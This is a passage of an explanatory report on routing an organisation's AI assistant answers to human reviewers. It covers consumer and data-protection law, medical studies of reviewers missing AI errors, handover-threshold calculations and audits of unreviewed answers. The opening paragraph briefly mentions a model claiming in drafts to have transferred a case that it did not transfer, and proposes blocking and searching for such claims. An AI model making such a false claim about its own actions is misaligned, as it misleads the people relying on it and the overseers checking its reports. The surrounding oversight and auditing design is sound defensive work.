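The software should also block drafts in which the model claims to have transferred a case. The software may miss some wordings, so once a day it can search the conversations for such claims and compare them with the queue's records. A tester can also send an invented case through each route every morning, which would reveal a queue that nobody is watching, for example because a team changed its name.

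The log needs to record separate times for the request, its arrival in the queue, its opening by a reviewer and the reply. As Brinsa's site Chatbots Behaving Badly explains, the interaction logs in New York City's proposed rules would distinguish reaching a person from joining a queue but wouldn't show whether the person solved the problem.

### What the law requires

Few of the main legal duties cover an assistant that answers an organisation's own staff, because most of them protect customers or people affected by a decision.

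| Law | Status in late 2026 | Does it cover answering questions? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Consumer Rights Directive, Article 6(1)(c) | In force | Yes, if the assistant is a way for consumers to contact a trader |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | In force | Only if the output amounts to a significant decision about a person |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Only in uses that the Act classes as high-risk |
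| New York City's proposed rules | Not final | Yes, for customer service connected with a sale or purchase |
| California Assembly Bill 1609 | Applies from 1 January 2027 | Yes, for customer service by businesses with revenue above $500 million |

The Consumer Rights Directive sets out what a trader must tell consumers before they buy something at a distance, including how to make contact. In case C-649/17, a German consumer association complained that Amazon didn't display a telephone number. As Unless recounts, the Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that traders did not always have to provide one. Online chat or a call-back service could be enough if customers could find it easily, make contact quickly and communicate efficiently.

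Unless takes this to mean that a chatbot can satisfy the duty. However, the Court was considering ways to reach the trader and did not decide whether software with no person behind it would be enough. The guide also quotes wording the EU has since replaced. Under Directive 2019/2161, which has applied since 28 May 2022, traders must give both a telephone number and an email address. Any other online channel that the trader has to list must allow quick and efficient contact. The law still contains no general right to speak to a person. The European Commission may address this in its planned Digital Fairness Act, which it had not published by mid-October 2026.

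Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Where a contract or consent permits the decision, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. The charity's assistant makes no decision about anyone when it explains the hardship fund to an adviser. If software rejected a client's application, that could well be a decision with significant effects.

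According to guidelines from European data protection authorities, a decision still falls under Article 22 if the reviewer clicks "approve" without considering the case. The Court of Justice went further in 2023, holding in case C-634/21 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. An assistant that labels applicants "not eligible" could raise the same issue if caseworkers nearly always follow the label. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with more permissive rules that depend on whether a person had meaningful involvement in the decision.

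Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The duty concerns the people who supervise the system, so it doesn't give an asker the right to a reviewer. An assistant that explains guidance is not normally high-risk, but one that assesses eligibility for essential public benefits on behalf of a public authority can be. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products regulated by EU safety law.

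New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed its rules on 20 October 2026. According to National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems*, a business would have to disclose that a system is automated and let customers transfer to a person in a single step. If nobody were available or the queue were unreasonably long, the business could explain another way to reach a person. Brinsa lists opening hours, an email address and a promised call-back time among the options. A business that offered no such route would be presumed deceptive, though it could contest this. Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026) adds that customers wouldn't have to justify asking for a person.

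Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that the proposal would apply to companies that do business in the city, even if they are based elsewhere. Fines would start at $525 and reach $3,500 for a third violation. The definition of customer service covers a merchant's help with a sale or purchase, so it excludes an adviser's questions to her own charity's assistant and probably excludes free housing advice to the public. Infobae, citing Bloomberg Law, reports that airlines and national banks would be exempt, but National Law Review treats the status of banks as unsettled.

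The timetable is also unclear. Early reports gave 19 November for the public hearing, but Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) gives 18 December. On 26 November, the law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) still described the rules as proposed.

California has already passed a law with time limits. Hunton's *California’s New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access* explains that large businesses must offer a simple way to request a person during regular business hours. They must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or give her an appointment time within one business day. They must also try to keep each later hold to 15 minutes and total hold time to an hour.

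Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, questions how much the New York proposal would help if the employees who answer must follow a script or lack the authority to fix anything. The charity could have the same problem. A reviewer can reach the locked-out client's case in three minutes, but the client will still have nowhere to sleep unless the reviewer can book emergency accommodation or call a solicitor.

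## What reviewers catch and how many errors remain

A senior caseworker can open a case within minutes, have the authority to act on it, and still approve a wrong answer. The value of handover depends on how often that happens. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where language models draft replies to patients and suggest diagnoses for doctors to check. (The charity and its figures remain invented.)

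### How often reviewers miss a mistake

An experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) comes closest to the charity's arrangement because its participants, like the charity's caseworkers, had to find a few bad drafts among many good ones. According to a summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary-care doctors from 13 clinical sites each handled 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the doctors corrected them before sending the replies. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. The patients weren't real, and four faulty drafts are too few to establish which kinds of error escape notice.

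Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output, leads people both to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that a system fails to flag, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A caseworker could approve the outdated 28-day deadline or fail to ask about a court hearing because the draft doesn't mention one.

Doctors trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors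 scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. About 70% of each group used the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. However, the trial compared wrong advice with correct advice and had no group without advice, so part of the difference may come from doctors lacking correct advice rather than from harm caused by the errors.

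In a pathology experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, the advice moved an expert's estimate across a 25% threshold. The change was right 29 times and wrong 38 times. The paper puts automation bias at about 7%, which is the 38 wrong changes as a share of all 560 assessments. That figure can't be compared with Biro and colleagues' two-thirds, which counts only the drafts that contained errors.

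### When review helps

Doctors often do better with a model's help than without it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, an assistant that answers dermatology questions from retrieved documents and cites them. Forty-six doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions and could change their answers after seeing CORA's answer and sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven doctors improved and one got worse.

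This result shows that the assistant helped the doctors, but the charity needs to know whether a reviewer improves the assistant's answers. Rearranging the paper's counts gives an estimate.

| CORA's answer | Doctor's final answer right | Doctor's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right (644 decisions) | 577 | 67 |
| Wrong (92 decisions) | 31 | 61 |

The doctors' final answers were wrong in 61 of the 92 decisions (66%) where CORA was wrong, almost the same miss rate as in Biro and colleagues' experiment. They also gave wrong final answers to 67 questions that CORA had answered correctly. CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, so sending its answers unreviewed would have produced fewer errors than letting these doctors decide.

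The comparison is a little unfair to reviewers, because the doctors were answering questions themselves, and someone who starts from a draft may be less likely to replace a correct answer. Even so, the counts suggest that successful corrections come from reviewers who already have the right answer. In all 31 cases where a doctor avoided CORA's mistake, the doctor had the right answer before seeing CORA's. In the 44 decisions where both started out wrong, no doctor found the right answer.

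*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) found a similar pattern in the combined results of 106 earlier experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when people were better at the task than the AI.

Trials with doctors are broadly consistent with this. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors who had a language model with doctors who had only conventional resources. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve the doctors' main score, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a later trial on managing patient care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that doctors with AI beat those with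 conventional resources, but didn't establish that they beat the AI alone.

Review is therefore most promising when the reviewer knows something the model doesn't, such as the trustees' decision to cut the hardship fund's deadline.

Effort also affects whether reviewers correct errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when they had a favourable attitude to AI, and when correction took extra effort. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, which found that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than they would writing the replies themselves.

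*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in hospitals that use these drafts with real patients, doctors used few of them and needed to edit nearly all of those they did use. These doctors clearly weren't approving everything without reading it, which is somewhat reassuring. But their edits may not correct the errors, since a doctor can shorten a reply and soften its tone while leaving the wrong dose in place.

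### Which remedies have evidence

**Warning signals** have the best direct evidence. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases using ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a red, amber or green rating for each recommendation, averaged from three different models' ratings. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

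The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. Other models may also find planted errors easier to recognise than mistakes a model makes by itself. At the charity, three models that read the same outdated note could all give the 28-day deadline a green light, which might make the caseworker less careful.

**Answering before seeing the draft** should give the reviewer her own opinion to compare with the model's. Chanda and colleagues' results fit this idea, since only doctors who already had the right answer caught errors. But all their doctors answered first and still missed two-thirds of CORA's errors. Everett and colleagues tried both orders, and both improved on conventional resources, which doesn't settle whether answering first catches more mistakes. Answering first also takes up much of the time the draft was meant to save. Before showing the draft, the charity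 could ask for a full answer in the most serious cases and for one fact, such as the deadline, in the rest.

**Opening the sources** helps reviewers catch unsupported answers but can mislead them when a source is wrong. Chanda and colleagues asked doctors to judge whether each citation supported CORA's answer. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the doctors who rated them found at least one supporting citation, and on 65.8% of the others. A missing or irrelevant citation is therefore a sign that the answer is more likely to be wrong.

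A citation that seems to support a wrong answer may persuade a reviewer to accept it. In the 48 decisions where the doctor had been right and CORA was wrong, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support in the citations, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a citation supported CORA. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the level of support at random, so a doctor whom CORA had already persuaded might have read its citations more generously. Still, the charity should expect the same problem with the hardship fund, where opening the outdated note would make a careful caseworker more confident in the wrong deadline. The review screen should show when someone last checked each source, and caseworkers need an easy way to look for newer documents.

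Explanations have a similar weakness. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made doctors less accurate, even when the advice came with visual explanations. It also cites a study by Umerenkov, which found that explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis although the explanations contained errors.

The charity could plant a few errors in the review queue to estimate what share of mistakes its reviewers catch, as the medical trials did, provided that the software stops every planted draft before it reaches an adviser. Those trials didn't test whether regular planting also makes reviewers more alert.

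**Second reviewers** may catch fewer of the remaining errors than a simple calculation suggests. If each reviewer independently missed 40% of errors, both would miss only 16%. That figure is calculated, not measured in an experiment, and the reviewers' misses are probably not independent. Two caseworkers who trust the same incorrect note will miss the same error, and the second may check less carefully if she can see that the first approved the draft. A second review makes most sense where a mistake would be very serious, with a reviewer who has different knowledge and can't see the earlier decision.

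**Limits on workload** have weaker support than common sense suggests. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, automation bias stayed at about 7% under time pressure, though experts' estimates seemed to be further from the truth when the bias occurred. The analysis was only descriptive because too little usable data remained for a formal test. The charity still has a good reason to limit queues, since urgent clients can't wait, but it shouldn't count on reviewers catching more errors when queues are shorter.

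### Correcting the handover threshold

The earlier threshold of $1-c/w$, where $c$ is the cost of a review and $w$ that of a wrong answer, assumed that reviewers catch everything. If they miss a share $m$ of errors, handing over a draft with probability $p$ of being right costs $c+m(1-p)w$ on average, because some wrong answers get through. Sending is now cheaper when

$$(1-p)w<c+m(1-p)w\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>1-\frac{c}{(1-m)w}$$

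With $c=£6$, $w=£60$ and $m=0.4$, the threshold falls from 0.90 to

$$1-\frac{6}{0.6\times60}\approx0.83$$

A review still costs the charity £6 but now removes only 60% of the expected loss. For drafts scoring between 0.83 and 0.90, that reduction is worth less than £6, so the software sends them without review.

The drafts themselves have not improved. Sending a draft with an 85% chance of being right has an expected cost of £9. Handing it over costs £6 plus 40% of £9, or £9.60, so sending it saves 60p. But the adviser then has a 15% chance of receiving a wrong answer, compared with 6% after a review. The lower threshold saves money but lets more errors through, so a fall in the handover rate after this correction isn't evidence that the assistant has become more reliable.

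If the caseworkers missed two-thirds of errors, as the doctors in Biro and colleagues' study did, the threshold would fall to 0.70. For a mistake that costs £1,200, a 40% miss rate lowers the threshold only from 0.995 to about 0.992, so imperfect review is still worth paying for when mistakes are expensive.

The value of $m$ must come from the kinds of case that reviewers receive. Zellinger and Thomson, whose own experiment assumed a perfect expert, point out that the relevant error rate is the expert's rate on *difficult* questions. A caseworker who catches nearly every mistake about office hours may still miss many about joint tenancies, and the software will mostly send her harder questions like those about tenancies.

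### The charity's month

Suppose the charity's confidence scores are too high, and 1,000 of the month's 10,000 drafts are wrong. The software hands over 1,500 drafts, including 400 of the wrong ones. Reviewers catch and correct 240 of those 400, or 60%.

| Group | Drafts | Wrong before review | Wrong when the adviser receives them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent without review | 8,500 | 600 | 600 |
| Handed over | 1,500 | 400 | 160 |
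| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 760 |

The residual error, the share of all questions that end in a wrong answer, is therefore 7.6%. Review cost £9,000 and, assuming each error would have cost £60, prevented £14,400 in losses. If the reviewers had caught only a third of the errors, they would have prevented £8,000 in losses, less than the review cost.

The reviewed answers are also wrong more often than the unreviewed ones, at 10.7% compared with 7.1%. The software is designed to send caseworkers the harder questions, and more than a quarter of the draft answers to those questions were wrong before review. A label saying "checked by a caseworker" would suggest to advisers that these answers were safer than the rest.

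To see what the charity should improve, let $e$ be the share of drafts that are wrong, $s$ the share of wrong drafts that the software hands over, and $1-m$ the share of those that reviewers catch. Then

$$\text{residual error}=e\,\bigl(1-s(1-m)\bigr)=0.10\times(1-0.4\times0.6)=0.076$$

The table gives the number of wrong answers left after 1,500 handovers.

| Wrong drafts handed over | Reviewers catch a third | Reviewers catch 60% | Reviewers catch 90% |
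|---|---|---|---|
| 150 (handovers chosen at random) | 950 | 910 | 865 |
| 400 | 867 | 760 | 640 |
| 600 | 800 | 640 | 460 |
| 800 | 733 | 520 | 280 |

The share of errors caught is the selection rate (the share of wrong drafts handed over) multiplied by the reviewers' catch rate, so raising either rate by half would reduce the remaining errors from 760 to 640. Each percentage point prevents more errors when added to the lower rate, which is currently selection. Handing over 50% of the wrong drafts instead of 40% would prevent 60 more errors, while raising the catch rate from 60% to 70% would prevent 40. Selection also has more room for improvement, because perfect selection with the present reviewers would leave 400 errors, whereas perfect reviewers would still leave 600 in drafts they never see. If reviewers caught only a third of the errors in the drafts they saw, the charity should improve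 review first.

Neither control can do much to reduce the 1,000 wrong drafts. Correcting the outdated hardship fund note would prevent a whole group of these errors and would cost less than a month of reviews.

This account assumes that reviewers add no errors. That is doubtful, because in Chanda and colleagues' counts, doctors ended up with the wrong answer in about 10% of the decisions where CORA was right. If caseworkers made correct drafts wrong at that rate, they would add about 114 errors among the 1,100 correct drafts they saw. These would offset nearly half of the 240 corrections and raise the residual error to about 8.7%. Caseworkers who start from a draft may introduce far fewer errors, but the charity should measure how many by keeping every original draft alongside the answer that replaced it.

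### Auditing the answers nobody reviewed

Of the 760 remaining errors, 600 are in answers that no caseworker saw. The charity can't count these errors from complaints, so it has to have people grade a random sample of the 8,500 answers.

Suppose it samples 400 and 7.1% turn out to be wrong. The usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.071\times0.929}{400}}\approx0.025$$

or about 2.5 percentage points either way. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4.6% to 9.6%, which is roughly 390 to 810 wrong answers a month. Halving the margin would take four times as many answers. At 12 minutes each, 400 answers take 80 hours to grade, so the charity might do this every quarter. The 2% of automatic drafts that its rule already selects for random review would supply about 170 answers a month, enough to notice a large change in between.

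The sample has to be random, so advisers' ratings or a selection of interesting questions can't replace it. If the charity wants to examine eviction questions more closely, it can sample more of them, as long as it gives each one less weight when calculating the overall rate.

The graders can miss errors too. If they miss 40%, as the charity's reviewers do, they will find about 17 wrong answers in a sample that contains 28, and the charity will report an error rate near 4% instead of the true 7%. Graders therefore need more time than reviewers have, access to every relevant document, and the current rules. They shouldn't see the assistant's confidence score.

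Two people can also grade the same sample separately, which allows an estimate of what both missed. If one finds 20 wrong answers, the other finds 18, and 12 are on both lists, then the estimated total is

$$\frac{20\times18}{12}=30$$

The two graders found 26 errors between them, so about four probably remain undetected. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The calculation assumes that the graders miss errors independently, so the estimate will be too low if both trust the same outdated note.

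Even a good audit of 400 answers provides little information about rare, serious errors. If none of the 400 contains advice that could lead someone to lose her home, the rate of such advice could still be as high as 0.75%, or 64 cases a month. The practical way to look for these errors is to sample more answers on high-stakes subjects.

The charity should audit reviewed answers separately to find out what its reviewers miss. The audit needs a large sample because only drafts that were wrong to begin with can be used to estimate the catch rate. Among 200 reviewed answers, about 53 would have started out wrong, which gives a margin of error of 13 percentage points either way. Planting errors is a faster way to measure the catch rate, though reviewers may find planted errors easier or harder to catch than real ones.

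### Qualifying the whole arrangement

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper largely from the AI company Scale AI, proposes that an organisation choosing between assistants judge each model together with its reviewers, rather than by the model's accuracy alone. The organisation sets a target for reliability, the share of cases that end correctly. It then looks for the cheapest handover rule that meets the target and tests that rule on new cases.

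If $\kappa$ is the share of cases that the software handles alone, $a$ the share of those it gets right, and $h$ the share of reviewed cases that end correctly, then reliability is

$$R=\kappa a+(1-\kappa)h$$

For the charity, this gives $0.85\times0.929+0.15\times0.893\approx0.924$, the complement of its 7.6% residual error.

The researchers tested the method with 16 AI systems on 750 audits of medical records. One audit asks whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and the method sent low-confidence verdicts to a clinician. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a reliability target of 76%, however, a clinician had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's confidence scores were better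 at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones. An organisation that compared only accuracy would have missed that GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review.

The researchers chose each confidence threshold on half the cases, then tested it unchanged on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound met the target. GLM-5.2 failed because its lower bound was 72.5%, although its estimated reliability was 76.2% with only 10.9% of cases reviewed. It would have failed even with perfect reviewers, because they would have seen too few cases. Across a range of targets, only 46% of the rules tested qualified when the researchers chose thresholds without a safety margin, compared with 95% when they used a margin of five points.

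The experiment's weak point is that no clinician reviewed any cases. The researchers assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end correctly, which also meant that no system could exceed 90% reliability. They acknowledge this and report that at least 67.7% of reviewed cases had to end correctly for Sonnet 5 to qualify, and at least 80.5% for GPT-5.4.

The experiments on human reviewers suggest that 90% is an optimistic estimate of the share of reviewed cases that end correctly. If Sonnet 5 was as accurate on the second half of the cases as on the first, about 46% of the verdicts it sent for review were already right. Reviewers would have to correct about 82% of the wrong ones to reach 90%. If they corrected only a third, about 64% of reviewed cases would end correctly, and Sonnet 5 would no longer qualify. If they corrected 60%, it would still qualify. This is a rough calculation from rounded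 figures, but it shows how much a claim about a model can depend on the accuracy of its reviewers, which nobody tested here.

The charity can use the same method with its own audit. Suppose it wants 92% reliability and treats its reviewers' figure of 89.3% as known. Its estimate of 92.4% is above the target, but with 400 graded answers the one-sided lower bound is about 90.6%, so the audit doesn't show that the charity meets the target. With the same error rate, it would need about 660 graded answers to support a target of 91%, and around 8,000, nearly everything it sent, to support 92%. It would do better to improve the assistant or settle for a lower target. It also can't reach 92% unless its reviewers catch at least half of the errors they see.

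In a single reliability figure, an error that wastes a form counts the same as one that leads to someone losing their home. Chatrath and colleagues therefore allow an organisation to add a separate limit on severe failures. The charity should set one for evictions and lockouts, and report it separately from the average.

### When to audit again

An audit covers one version of the assistant, one mix of questions and one set of documents. Chatrath and colleagues classify later changes by how much of the work must be redone. If the target or the cost of review changes, the existing results still hold and the organisation only needs to recalculate. If the definition of a correct answer changes, people can regrade the stored answers, as long as the records contain everything the new definition requires. If the system, its tools, its surroundings or the mix of cases changes materially, the organisation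 must run the test again.

The paper doesn't cover permissions, but they determine what evidence the model receives, so a significant change to them should count as a change to the system. The charity might apply the rules like this.

| Change | What the charity should do |
|---|---|
| A caseworker's time becomes more expensive | Recalculate the threshold from existing grades |
| New reviewers join, or the review screen changes | Measure the catch rate again |
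| The trustees change a rule | Correct the source, regrade stored answers that depend on the rule and ask those questions again |
| The model, prompt, search method or passage splitting changes | Run the test questions again and audit a new sample |
| The charity adds or removes a whole source | Run the test questions again and audit the subjects that the source covers |
| A team gains or loses access to a source | Repeat the leak tests, then audit answers from that team's accounts |
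| Clients start using the assistant as well as advisers | Carry out a complete new audit |

Somebody edits a document at the charity nearly every day, so a full audit after each edit would be impractical. The team can instead run a fixed set of a few hundred questions every night from several kinds of account, using expected answers that the source owners keep up to date. If an edit changes an answer that should have stayed the same, the team can investigate the next morning. The nightly run can't replace the random sample, because developers gradually adjust an assistant to suit questions they see repeatedly, and advisers ask new ones.

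Permission changes are easy to overlook because no error appears. Suppose the charity removes the North team's access to a folder of old case files that also contains the only current note on rent deposits. North advisers now get answers about deposits from an older note. The leak tests still pass, and overall accuracy hardly changes because few questions are about deposits. An audit that pooled every team's answers could easily miss this, so the charity should record which groups each asker belonged to and check that no group gets much less accurate answers than the rest.

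Each audit should also record the model version, the date of the index and the permissions in force. Otherwise, if the supplier updates the model without notice, the charity may quote last quarter's error rate even though it was measured on an older version. The charity can ask the supplier for a fixed version and treat any unexplained shift in the nightly answers as a reason to start a new audit.
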